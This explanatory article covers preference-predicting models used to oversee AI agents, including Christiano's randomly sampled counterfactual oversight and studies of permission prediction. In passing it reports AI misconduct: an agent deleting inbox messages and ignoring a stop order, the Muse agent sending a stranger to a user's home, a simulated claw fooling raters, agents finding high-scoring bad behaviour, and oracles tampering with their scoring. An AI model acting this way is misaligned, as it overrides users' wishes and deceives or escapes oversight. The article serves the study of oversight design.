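# Models that predict a person's preferences, used to oversee AI agents

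## Why an agent's overseer might need to predict a person's answers

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as sending email, running code, booking flights or paying bills. That person, whose wishes the agent should follow, is its principal. Principals now delegate more actions than they can review. One remedy is a second model, a predictor, that estimates how the particular principal would answer if asked about each action. Software then allows the action, blocks it or refers it to the principal, depending on the predicted answer. A mismatch occurs when the predicted answer differs from the principal's actual answer.

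Consumer agents with this much reach are recent. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an agent designed to work across a person's email, calendar, payments, health, shopping and smart-home apps, as the reporter Katie Paul wrote at the time. OpenAI opened its rival agents, Dots, to Plus subscribers on December 2. Plus users in the United States can also now complete purchases inside ChatGPT, with their approval, as Ortiz reported in *Dots opens up* (2026).

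Suppose Ruth has an AI assistant that can read and send her email, open her files and pay from her bank account. On an ordinary day it takes about four hundred actions. Most are routine, such as opening a message, filing an invoice or looking up a train, but a few are not, such as answering a client who is late paying or deleting a folder. This morning Ruth asked it to plan a weekend at her sister's for under $600.

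### Four hundred prompts a day

Ruth could insist on approving every action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives an idea of how long that would take. In its experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, covering an inbox, a trip to the airport and the evening after it. The 34 participants who had to rule on every action spent 142 seconds doing so, about eight seconds per action. At that pace, Ruth would spend about 53 minutes a day on approvals, spread over 400 interruptions, and could have done a good part of the work herself in that time.

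A person asked to approve each of an agent's actions would also stop reading the requests. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they do object when they have something worth reading. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was arguing for its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the fall over the session looks like fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users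 who end up approving prompts mainly to keep the agent going. It adds that users are strained by having to pursue a goal with the agent while judging whether each step is accurate, safe and likely to cause trouble later.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) draws on 290 reports of file damage by agents. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without any prompts, accepting the risk because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. Some people instead watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic showing that experienced users auto-approve more often but also interrupt more often. Interrupting helps only if it happens in time and the agent obeys. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages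 from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents and found that they tended towards one of two extremes, either frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer that the user could barely see or control.

Ruth could compromise by writing rules in advance, which Yan also tested. Thirty-five participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but these participants let through more actions outside the assigned task than people who had decided on every action separately. Most of them seem to have wanted to decide case by case. A predictor might help by judging each case without prompting the person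 every time.

### Supervised delegation

The idea that people should delegate tasks to AI under supervision, and that part of this supervision must be automated, is older than these products. Tallinn and Ngo set it out in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, when GPT-3 was still their example of a capable language model. They want to avoid relying on two ways of relating to AI. The first treats AI as a tool with a fixed interface and set of functions, which stops working once a system can take on almost any task a person can put into words and make its own decisions along the way. The second is full autonomy, in which an AI acquires goals during training and pursues them indefinitely, perhaps with no human able to veto its actions.

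Supervised delegation lies between the two. The AI can infer what people want and act flexibly, but only on request, and it has no lasting goals outside the tasks it has been given. Tallinn and Ngo call such a delegate aligned with its principal if it tries to do only what that person intends, within the scope of the delegated tasks. The scope is whatever a competent listener would take the principal's words to cover, given their context and unspoken implications. A delegate would not do anything outside that scope, even if it would benefit the principal, and Tallinn and Ngo suggest penalising an AI for out-of-scope conduct even when it was welcome.

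Why automate any of the supervision? Tallinn and Ngo first want users to rate their own AIs' behaviour, because developers cannot foresee every use. They then give reasons why human ratings will fall short:

- Training can run to billions of steps, far more than people can rate.
- In real-world work an AI may decide faster, and produce more data, than people can follow.
- The more capable the AI, the harder it is to tell whether it is behaving as intended. Experts at chess and Go already struggle to tell an AI's blunders from its brilliant moves.
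- An AI that learns from human ratings can learn to fool the raters. In one experiment people rewarded a simulated robot claw for grasping a ball, and it learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it.

Ruth's problem is mainly an everyday version of the second of these. She could judge any single email, but she can't review four hundred actions. A predictor can handle that volume. It does much less to prevent deception, because a model that learns from Ruth's answers also learns from the ones she gave when she had been misled.

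### Four things a predictor could aim at

"What Ruth wants" is ambiguous in a way that matters in practice. Tallinn and Ngo quote the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who distinguishes between aligning AI with a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. Someone building a predictor can reduce this list to about four targets. Suppose that Ruth's assistant, while planning the weekend, proposes to read her last three months of bank transactions to see what she can afford.

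| Target | What the predictor estimates | Verdict on reading the transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Click | What Ruth would press if the prompt appeared now | Allow. She is busy, and the prompt mentions her trip |
| Authorisation | What her instructions permit | Block. She set a price limit and did not mention her accounts |
| Considered judgement | What she would say with full information and time to think | Allow less. The balance is enough, and the transactions show payments to a therapist |
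| Values | What matters to her, whether or not she would say so | Unclear. She cares about her privacy and about staying out of debt, and the records would show that even a $600 trip would overdraw her account |

Clicks are the easiest of these to collect, since every prompt yields one, but they are a poor guide to the other three. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's scripted day were overreach, meaning that they went beyond what the principal had authorised. One of the seven was reading recent bank transactions. In one group, a model reviewed every action first and referred the doubtful ones to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. The participants approved the overreach 142 times out of 308. A model that predicted those clicks perfectly would have let through the same 46%. The rate may be lower in real use, because the day was simulated and nobody's real bank records were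 open, but fatigue pushes it up. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found in interviews with software practitioners that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness and delivery pressure. A model that learns from such approvals will also learn the effects of tiredness.

If Ruth actually presses "allow", she gives the assistant permission to read the records, which is an objection to treating all this as error. But even an accurate prediction that she would have pressed it gives no permission. So a predictor of clicks can reasonably settle questions that Ruth's instructions leave open, but it is a weak basis for going beyond them.

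People can disagree about what they authorised an agent to do. In September 2026 Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, put Muse in charge of selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse struck a deal, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent a message saying that Robb was there, as Sataua reported in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (2026). Robb was out and knew nothing about it. Sood, in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026), found it unclear at first whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones it already had. The second turned out to be closer to what happened. Robb had supplied the address as a pickup location and had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*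 (2026). He had expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit. A Meta executive said the company's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". Both accounts can be correct, because the permission covered the messages but a sensible reading of the task did not include sending a stranger to Robb's home without checking with him.

A prediction of Robb's considered judgement would probably have stopped the visit, but only if the predictor had known that he was out. As *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, a line reading "send reply to buyer" looks harmless on its own. Data on considered judgements also take a lot of work to collect, because someone has to think through the full facts.

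Values are harder still, because no single answer from Ruth is enough to establish what they are. They are also the riskiest to act on, because an AI that aims at her values might conclude that it understands them better than she does and disobey her. For this reason, Tallinn and Ngo want AIs to defer to an explicit instruction not to act.

### One person, many raters, fixed rules

A predictor of Ruth's answers resembles two more familiar devices, and it is easy to confuse it with them.

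A reward model learns to imitate people's evaluations of an AI's behaviour. Developers collect ratings, usually from many people, train the reward model to reproduce them, and then use its scores in place of human ratings while they train the AI. This lets a modest number of human judgements guide a very long training run, and it can teach things that people cannot demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. The agent learns a general standard of good conduct before Ruth starts using it. Her predictor works later, on one proposed action at a time, and has to be right about her in particular. If most people would let an assistant read their bank records and Ruth would not, a reward model that has correctly learned the majority view will still be wrong about Ruth.

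The two overlap, however, because people often agree. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts a user's decisions about which data an agent may use. It was right 66.9% of the time with no record of that user's earlier decisions, and one to four examples from the user improved accuracy by 10.8%. Much of such a model's accuracy about Ruth therefore comes from data about other people.

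A fixed safety rule applies regardless of what the person wants. Michael and Roesner give the example of a product that sends passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule doesn't suit a customer who wants to use a specialist travel agency, or one who never wants to share a passport at all. Fixed rules are still useful where the harm is grave and no plausible principal would want it, since there is little point in predicting Ruth's answer in such cases. Anthropic, for instance, designed Claude Code's automated check never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination.

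### The basic loop

Put together, oversight by prediction runs as follows.

1. The agent proposes an action and holds it. Ruth's assistant asks to open her bank transactions.
2. The predictor receives the action, the task, and what it has on record about Ruth, and estimates her answer and how likely that estimate is to be right.
3. The software allows the action if a "yes" is likely enough, blocks it if a "no" is, and otherwise refers it to Ruth.
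4. Ruth also answers some of the cases that the software could have settled without her, and the system compares her answers with the predicted ones. Every mismatch goes on record.

Parts of this loop are already on sale. SiliconANGLE reported at the launch of Muse that Meta had built it with a separate component called Sentinel, which checks everything that leaves the agent's machine against the user's existing policies and asks the user if none applies. Checking existing policies was not enough in the case of Robb's keyboard. Muse already had permission to send replies, so he was not asked again. A predictor would have had to estimate whether Robb would agree to this particular buyer coming to his building that night.

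Blocking an action may not prevent what a person objects to. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. This is useful if Ruth objects only to the use of her bank records and the assistant can plan her weekend without them. But if she objects to anyone working out her finances, an assistant that turns to the receipts in her email is still doing what she objects to. The predictor therefore has to judge the purpose of an action as well as the particular file or payment.

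A busy principal will be tempted to drop the last step, but the loop depends on it. Referred cases produce actual answers, but only for actions the predictor was already unsure about. When the predictor is confident but wrong, the action goes ahead and Ruth may never hear of it. Experiments with reward models give some idea of what follows. Tallinn and Ngo report that once people stopped supplying new ratings, the agents in training eventually found undesirable behaviour that still earned high scores. Some of the confident predictions must therefore go to Ruth as well, and some designs choose them at random.

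## Asking the person at random and predicting the rest

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a system that asks a person about one decision in 100,000, chosen at random, and predicts the person's answer for every decision. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* lists a $50,000 grant for him to study the idea at the University of California, Berkeley.

The name "human in the counterfactual loop" is based on two older terms. A system with a human in the loop does what a person tells it to do. A system with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that does what it thinks the person would have told it to do if it had asked.

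### One coin flip per decision

Whenever the system needs the person's view, it goes through these steps:

1. It flips a biased coin that rarely lands heads. Christiano's example is 0.001% of the time.
2. Whichever way the coin lands, it predicts what the person would say if it had landed heads.
3. It acts on that prediction, as though the person had really given that answer.
4. After heads, it also sends the person the case with the relevant context. The answer can arrive long after the action, and the system learns from it.

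A system making a million decisions a day would send the person about ten. The answers usually come too late to change those decisions, but they give the predictor the person's actual judgments to predict, and they correct it when it is wrong.

Ruth's assistant takes four hundred actions a day, so at Christiano's rate it would ask her one question every 250 days. He has larger operations in mind, such as one operator overseeing a warehouse of thousands of machines, and he suggests that many similar systems could share the answers. Shared answers are less useful for predicting one person's preferences, so Ruth would need a much higher rate, such as 1%, which would give her four questions a day.

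Christiano gives two reasons for not lowering the rate of asking the person to zero. A person who is asked very rarely forgets what the job is, and the predictor needs data, though how much depends on what else it knows. Someone who has heard a colleague say "please be careful with those boxes" can guess the colleague's view of a plan that involves dropping them, without having seen a box dropped. A weak predictor can't make such inferences, so it has to ask often.

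The main advantage is that oversight takes little human time. One person can oversee many machines, and none of them has to wait for an answer. Someone with ten cases a day can also spend ten minutes on each, look things up and ask a colleague, so the predictor learns something close to a considered judgement. Because there is time for slow answers, Christiano suggests that a group, or even a democracy, could provide them.

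He also claims that if the predictor is good, every failure happens either because it got the person wrong or because the person would have made the same mistake. Suppose Ruth's assistant sends a client an old draft of a contract. If she would have stopped it, the prediction was wrong, but if she would have approved it, asking her would not have helped. It may be hard to tell which happened, because by the time anyone asks Ruth, she knows it was the wrong draft.

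### Why the checked cases can stand for the rest

Developers usually train a predictor by collecting labelled examples, fitting the model to them and then using it. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, also by Christiano, starts with two familiar problems with this approach. The examples go out of date as the world changes, and they may contain accidental patterns. If every payment Ruth approved in the first month was both under $50 and to a railway company, the predictor could learn either rule, and its data wouldn't show which was hers.

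*Trial without Error* (2017) used human supervision only at the start. A person watched a game-playing agent for four hours and blocked its disastrous moves, and a model learned to imitate the blocking. In Atari games with simple kinds of disaster, the model prevented all of them. It prevented only some of the more complex kinds, because the agent found situations where the model failed to block disastrous moves.

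Christiano's remedy is to keep collecting labels after deployment, from a random subset of the real cases, and to choose that subset only after the learner has dealt with each case. The argument is short. Let *m* be 1 if the predicted and actual answers differ in some case and 0 if they agree, and let *c* be 1 if the system checks that case with the person. If the coin is independent of everything about the case, including the prediction, then

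P(*m* = 1 | *c* = 1) = P(*m* = 1 | *c* = 0).

A predictor that is wrong in 3% of the checked cases is therefore wrong in about 3% of the unchecked ones, within sampling error. This includes errors from accidental patterns. If the railway rule starts to cause errors in real use, they will appear about as often in the checked cases as in the unchecked ones.

This should also hold for an AI that behaves well only when it thinks somebody is checking, because it can't pick up clues about a check that nobody has decided on yet. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* lists this as one reason why testing an AI on deliberately difficult inputs may miss its worst behaviour.

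The result depends on several conditions that an ordinary product could easily break. The learner must be unable to foresee the flip. The guarantee is lost if the designer checks every hundredth action, or only the ones Ruth's assistant takes while she is at her desk. Christiano doubts that anyone would really need a cryptographically secure random number generator. The system must also keep learning, or the checks will record its errors without reducing them. Finally, the system must cooperate with the scheme. Christiano admits that an AI that wanted to cut the person out would have many opportunities, and that prediction does little to change this.

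The prediction must also not influence the person's answer. This condition is clearest in a related proposal, the counterfactual oracle. An oracle here is an AI that only answers questions, and its answers may make themselves true. If an oracle says a company's shares will fall by evening and everyone trusts it, they will sell and the shares will fall. The proposal hides the oracle's answers in some randomly chosen episodes and trains the oracle only on those, comparing its answers with what happened when nobody had read them.

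Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that Christiano's scheme applies the same device to imitating a person. Whoever supplies the training answer may see the question, but the oracle's output must stay hidden until it is scored. This is a problem for step 3 above. If the assistant has already sent the email when Ruth gets the question, she may well approve it for that reason. So the system should either hold back the actions it checks or show her each case as it stood before the assistant acted, without the prediction.

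Hiding an oracle's output may not be enough to make it safe. In the comments under Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that a capable enough oracle could try to tamper with the physical machine that does the scoring. Dai first thought the precautions made this much less likely, but later came to see the problem as harder. Another commenter noted that hiding one oracle's answers does not hide other oracles' answers, so several oracles forecasting the same market could still learn to manipulate it. Ruth would have a mild version of this problem if she used two assistants and each learned from answers the other had influenced.

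### Faults too rare to be sampled

The guarantee concerns average error, and a serious fault can leave the average almost unchanged. If the system checks a fraction *q* of its decisions, an average of (1 − *q*)/*q* instances of a given fault go unchecked before it checks one. At 1%, that is 99 instances. At Christiano's 0.001%, it is about 100,000, and there is about a 5% chance that at least 300,000 go unchecked first.

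Suppose Ruth's assistant makes some particular mistake once a week, such as copying a client into an email that criticises that client.

| Share of actions checked | Questions to Ruth | Instances before a check, on average | Time until a check, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | One every 250 days | 99,999 | About 1,900 years |
| 1% | 4 a day | 99 | About 2 years |
| 10% | 40 a day | 9 | 10 weeks |

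In the first two rows she would surely hear about it from the client first.

Christiano works through the 1% case in *Handling adversarial errors* and calls it probably the biggest reason to ask fairly often. Asking only 1% of the time also weakens a kind of theorem, common in machine learning, that limits the total number of mistakes a learner will make. A learner can only correct the mistakes that somebody points out, so at a 1% rate, a limit of ten mistakes allows about a thousand bad decisions.

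One of his examples shows how much damage a small error can do. Someone asks an AI whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer, they ask the same question about each half of the range and see whether the three answers are consistent. They then pick one half at random, split it, and repeat the process until they reach a single number, which they check by hand. Suppose the AI mistakes 1 for a prime but is right about every other number. Its answers are all consistent with one another, but its answer to the original question is wrong. The check finds the error only if the random path ends at 1, which has a 1 in 8,000 chance of happening. If someone asks again the next day, the AI will almost certainly be wrong again.

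Whether this matters depends on the stakes. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano argues that continual retraining is enough if no small number of decisions matters much. Let ρ be the largest loss any one decision can cause, *k* the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from the latest data, and *T* the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss, compared with a system that had the right objective from the start, to grow no faster than ρ*k*√*T*, so that the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. But ρ*k*, the damage possible before retraining, has to be small compared with everything at stake, and checking only a few cases in effect makes *k* larger. Misfiling invoices meets this condition, but emptying Ruth's savings account doesn't, because the money is gone by the time the system learns that she objects.

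Arguments of this type are still in use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on continued training to limit errors after deployment, accepts that some outputs will be misaligned, and treats high-stakes uses as a further problem.

### Checking some cases more than others

The obvious remedy is to check risky actions more often. Suppose Ruth's assistant takes four hundred actions a day, ten of them payments, and checks half the payments and 1% of everything else with her. On an average day she sees five payments and about four other actions. Payments are then more than half of what she sees but only 2.5% of what the assistant does, so the raw error rate among the checked actions no longer reflects the error rate among the rest. Weighting corrects for this by counting each checked payment as two actions and each other checked action as a hundred. The correction works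 only if every kind of action has some chance of being checked, and it makes the estimate noisier, because one mismatch over a routine email now counts a hundred times.

*Online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes*, which develops an idea of the researcher Jessica Taylor, turns this into a theorem. The learner checks each action with a probability proportional to its estimated risk of catastrophe, and never below a base rate. For example, if the tolerated risk is one in a million and the learner checks an action with that risk 10% of the time, it checks any action with ten times that risk every time. In this model a check replaces the action, so it can prevent the harm as well as teach the learner. Both the number of checks and the total loss grow at most in proportion to *T* to the power 5/6, where *T* is the number of decisions. If the number of decisions rises 64-fold,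 the limit on checks rises only 32-fold.

The theorem also assumes that some safe option always exists and that the learner never underestimates a risk. The second assumption is hard to meet. If Ruth's assistant knows that a payment is dangerous, frequent checks will catch its errors. But a fault that looks harmless is checked only at the base rate, so a hundred instances may pass before anyone sees one.

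Christiano looked for a way around this in *Active learning for opaque predictors*, which asks whether the predictors could be used to choose the most informative questions. One way is to keep several predictors that all fit the record so far and ask about cases where their predictions differ. In the railway example, one predictor might have learned to allow payments under $50 and another to allow payments to railways. Ruth's answer about a $45 payment to a stranger would rule one of them out, but random checks might take months to reach such a case.

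Searching for disagreements can itself be dangerous, because a malicious predictor could disagree on purpose about some bizarre question that does harm when it reaches the person. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* therefore considers only questions that arise in the ordinary course of work, one at a time, and asks the person whenever predictors with good records disagree significantly. A disagreement may come when the system cannot pause for an answer. The scheme also assumes that at least one predictor is good. If all of them share a mistake about Ruth, they will agree with one another and the system will never ask her, so some purely random checks would still be necessary to find the mistake.

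Developers can also have a red team try to construct the rare cases in advance by searching for inputs that make the system fail. In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), Christiano thought this could not work on its own but might combine well with other methods. The Alignment Research Center adds that users may find failures the red team missed, either by accident or by searching with more resources. Constructed cases also give no estimate of how often the system fails in real use, because they are not sampled from it.

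### Letting predicted approval choose the action

Christiano also considered letting the predictor choose actions, instead of only judging those that something else proposed. In *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur estimates the rating that his overseer, Hugh, would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent would instead look for the action that best achieves some outcome.

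Christiano expects Arthur's failures to be less severe than those of an agent built to pursue a goal. If designers get a goal slightly wrong, a capable agent will pursue the wrong goal and has reason to hide this. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, he gets a careless agent, and will probably notice. However, Arthur can do no better than Hugh can recognise. At chess, Arthur plays the moves Hugh would think good, even if Arthur could have found better ones. Christiano hopes to reduce this limitation by imagining a Hugh with more time, assistants and computers.

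The ratings have to reflect how bad each error is. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh would instead give 0.995 for waiting when the bridge was sound, waiting has an expected rating of just over 0.995, so Arthur waits. A predictor of Ruth's yes-or-no answers has the same problem as the 0-or-1 ratings, because "probably yes" doesn't show how much she would mind if the answer were no.

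The meaning of "at length" also matters. *Abstract approval-direction*, a later version, has the agent choose what its operator would consider good "upon reflection", and notes that a formal definition would have to define both the operator and the reflection. Because very long reflection might change what a person cares about, Christiano prefers something like a few hours at a desk under normal conditions, which is also easier to predict. He still wants Arthur to consult the real Hugh sometimes when the stakes are high, even if Arthur already knows the answer, because Arthur would feel just as sure if he were wrong about Hugh.

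### Predicting slow judgements from quick ones

All of this requires a model of what people conclude after thinking, but such conclusions take a long time to collect. In 2017 and 2018, the research organisation Ought and a group at Oxford tried to get around this problem. They planned to collect many quick judgements and a few slow ones, and to learn to predict the slow ones from the quick ones. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans linked the work to agents that take the action people would approve of most after slow judgement.

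Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, asked volunteers to make rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. They also asked volunteers whether politicians' statements were true, and let them search the web for those. For the estimates, each volunteer gave a probability after 15 seconds, could revise it over the next minute, and then had three more minutes to reach a slow judgement. For the political statements, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. More than 800 people supplied about 25,000 judgements.

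The team then trained several models to predict slow judgements that it had left out of the training data. It scored the models by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the one the person gave.

| Predictor | Estimates | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best model, all slow judgements available for training | 0.098 | 0.123 |
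| Best model, 97% of those slow judgements removed | 0.112 | 0.127 |

Losing nearly all the slow judgements did limited damage, but Evans and colleagues concluded that their data were a poor test of the plan. People changed their minds less than the team had hoped when they had more time, so a quick answer was often close to the slow one. The volunteers were also hard to tell apart by skill, and the team could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally skilled. The model that did best overall ignored who was answering and what the question said. It pooled everyone's judgements of the same question, which doesn't help with a question that nobody has answered yet.

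The team recommended tasks that reward longer thought, many more answers from each person, and questions of taste as well as fact. It had started one such task, asking researchers to rate how useful machine-learning papers were for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* lists the data-collection app as discontinued. Some of the difficulty came from the language models of the time, which the team found hard to train on fewer than 2,500 questions per task without the models memorising the data. Today's models start with far more knowledge of the world, but they still need evidence of how one person differs from another.

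## How a model of one person's decisions is built

A predictor can use four kinds of data to learn how Ruth differs from other people: the approvals and refusals she has already given, the rules she has written down, her answers to a questionnaire or interview, and the decisions of people who resemble her. On her first day with the assistant, she has no history, but she can fill in a questionnaire, and other people's decisions are already on file. After a month, her history may include many decisions about emails and train tickets but none about bank records.

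Wu and colleagues, whose predictor of data permissions came up earlier, used all of these except written rules and partly measured what each contributed.

### A predictor built from 205 people's answers

The team recruited 205 adults in the United States and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person read short invented scenarios and answered 20 questions about sharing data. For example, the assistant might need a social security number to fetch last year's tax filing. Participants could answer "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share". In five of the questions, the assistant also requested data that the task did not need, and the team had warned participants that this could happen.

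The predictor combines two methods. The first is in-context learning, which puts examples in a language model's prompt for it to follow, without retraining. Here the prompt told OpenAI's o3-mini to act as a permission assistant, described the person's age, education, use of AI and attitude to privacy, and listed some of the person's earlier decisions. The model returned "allow" or "deny" with a confidence score. It can predict decisions about kinds of data that no participant has ruled on, because it already has general knowledge about things such as passports and driving licences.

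The second method, collaborative filtering, is the one shops use to recommend products that similar customers bought. Imagine a table with a row for each person and a column for each request, in which most cells are empty. The method fills the gaps by using people whose known answers are alike. In the version that Wu and colleagues chose, each person *u* and each request *r* has a list of numbers, *e*(*u*) and *e*(*r*), which the software computes by repeatedly averaging over the people and requests linked to it. The predicted score multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

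score(*u*, *r*) = *e*₁(*u*)*e*₁(*r*) + *e*₂(*u*)*e*₂(*r*) + …

A score above a threshold means "allow". If Ruth has refused the same three requests as a group of other people, her numbers end up close to theirs, and their refusal of a fourth request lowers her score for it. The method can't score a request that isn't in the table.

To combine collaborative filtering with the language model, the team added the most certain collaborative filtering results, which covered 35% of requests, to the language model's prompt as extra examples. Including the less certain results made the combined model worse. The team then tested each model on questions left out of its training data, which still included other answers from the same people.

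| Predictor | Accuracy on all requests | Refusals wrongly predicted as permission | Accuracy when confident | Share of requests decided when confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 83.3% | 16.7% | 95.8% | 27.3% |
| In-context learning | 84.4% | 17.9% | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Both | 85.1% | 15.2% | 94.4% | 25.9% |

At the threshold that produced the 94.4% figure, the combined model left 74.1% of requests undecided. If all of Ruth's four hundred daily actions were requests like these, she would still face about 296 prompts. Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better on the confident cases. The main benefits of combining the methods were somewhat fewer wrong permissions and the ability to handle new kinds of data.

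### What each kind of data added

When the model worked from the questionnaire, without any earlier decisions, it was 66.9% accurate. This is a weak result, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the data were permissions, so a program that allowed everything would have been 69.3% accurate. The model was still more useful than that program, because it blocked about 69% of the requests that people refused.

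Some questionnaire answers were related to people's choices. Participants under 25 chose "always share" 35.0% of the time, compared with 25.5% for those over 55. Stated concerns matched choices in some areas but not others. People who named travel as a concern chose "always share" for 20.3% of travel data, compared with 36.0% among all participants, but people who named finance were no stricter about financial data than anyone else. Longer interviews can give a model more information, and some digital twins use them. A digital twin is a language model given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would.

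A little history helped much more. Decisions from one to four queries raised accuracy to 77.7%. One query could involve several pieces of data, so this usually meant more than four decisions. With the full history, which covered four to 16 queries, accuracy reached 85.1%, and the model wrongly turned 15.2% of refusals into permissions, half the share with no history.

Other people's decisions help predict one person's because people often agree. Almost everyone gave the same answer about sharing their music listening history, but participants split almost evenly over account credentials, employment details and driving licence numbers. The model was most accurate on questions where people agreed, where a single rule for everyone would have done nearly as well. It was right every time about hobbies and fitness goals but only 59.1% of the time about payment details, where it predicted refusal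 for 87.5% of the requests that people had allowed. Its mistakes about payment details were mostly refusals, which would delay Ruth or give her an extra prompt but wouldn't expose her card number.

Accuracy also varied widely from person to person. The model predicted every decision correctly for 12.7% of participants, but averaged only 69.7% accuracy for the fifth who were hardest to predict. It was right 49% of the time for one participant, who shared data freely for travel, health and smart-home tasks but tended to refuse for finance, shopping and social tasks. Wu and colleagues suspect that the history of sharing led the model to expect permission in the areas where this person tended to refuse, and that the history of refusals led it to expect refusal in the areas where they shared freely. The model could easily mispredict the decisions of someone like Ruth in the same way, who might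 be relaxed about her calendar and strict about her bank account.

All these figures probably overstate how well the predictor works, because the team tested it only on cases where participants chose "always share" or "never share". For data that the tasks needed, participants chose one of those two less than half the time. In the other cases, they wanted the assistant to ask again. The 85.1% therefore excludes decisions that people weren't ready to make permanent, which an assistant in daily use would also have to handle.

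### How much a past approval proves

A predictor trained on past answers will also learn people's mistakes. No participant in Wu and colleagues' study consistently shared what the tasks needed and withheld the rest. When the assistant asked for unnecessary data that participants believed was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time.

*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) gives another reason not to treat a person's first answer as final. It compared users' decisions about smartphone permissions with those of language models. When the two disagreed, users who were asked about it afterwards preferred the model's choice 49% of the time. Some may have just deferred to the model, but if only half of them had really changed their minds, about a quarter of the model's apparent errors would match what the user wanted on reflection.

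*Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated clicks on "allow" should not by themselves count as a wish for the system to make the same decision in future. It notes that two coding tools, Copilot CLI and Codex, already distinguish one-time approvals from those that last a whole session or longer. A predictor could record which kind of approval a person gave, how long they took to answer, and how many prompts they had already seen that day. It could then give their sixtieth approval of an afternoon less weight than a refusal they had stopped to think about.

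### Telling the agent or showing it

Ruth could also write down what she wants. A written rule can cover cases that have never come up, and she can read and correct it. But most of the people in Yan's experiment who had to set standing rules chose "ask", which gives a predictor little information about what they would decide.

Applying written rules also requires a way to identify which actions they cover. Yan built a classifier that reads a software tool's description and labels what the tool can do, such as spend money or delete files. Its full set of labels matched the human labels for 69% of 100 new tools, which included deliberately hard ones. Because it labels the tool rather than each use of it, a rule about sending messages would apply in the same way to a note to Ruth's sister and a reply to an angry client.

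Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, examined whether a person's instructions or choices are more informative. They asked 267 people to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, where each lottery had its own prizes and probabilities. The participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their own choices while writing, and their bonus could depend on how well the agent chose. Finally, they made 13 new choices, without knowing that these would serve as the test.

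For each person, Ellis and Huang set up one agent that received the 13 earlier choices and another that received the written instructions. Both agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

| Information about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from those 13 choices | 73% |

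Two earlier choices from the harder questions were enough to match the accuracy achieved with the written instructions. Two from the easy questions, where one lottery was plainly better, raised accuracy only to 68%. A new assistant might therefore learn more from asking Ruth two well-chosen questions than from a week of approvals that almost anyone would have given.

The 73% for Claude's instructions suggests that the problem lies in how people write, since text could carry nearly as much information as the choices themselves. People wrote 239 characters on average and Claude wrote 1,546. The choices had their biggest advantage among people whose preferences were hard to put into words. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, gives each prize a value *v* and weights it by its probability, so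 this person's values satisfy

*v*(30) > 0.8 *v*(40).

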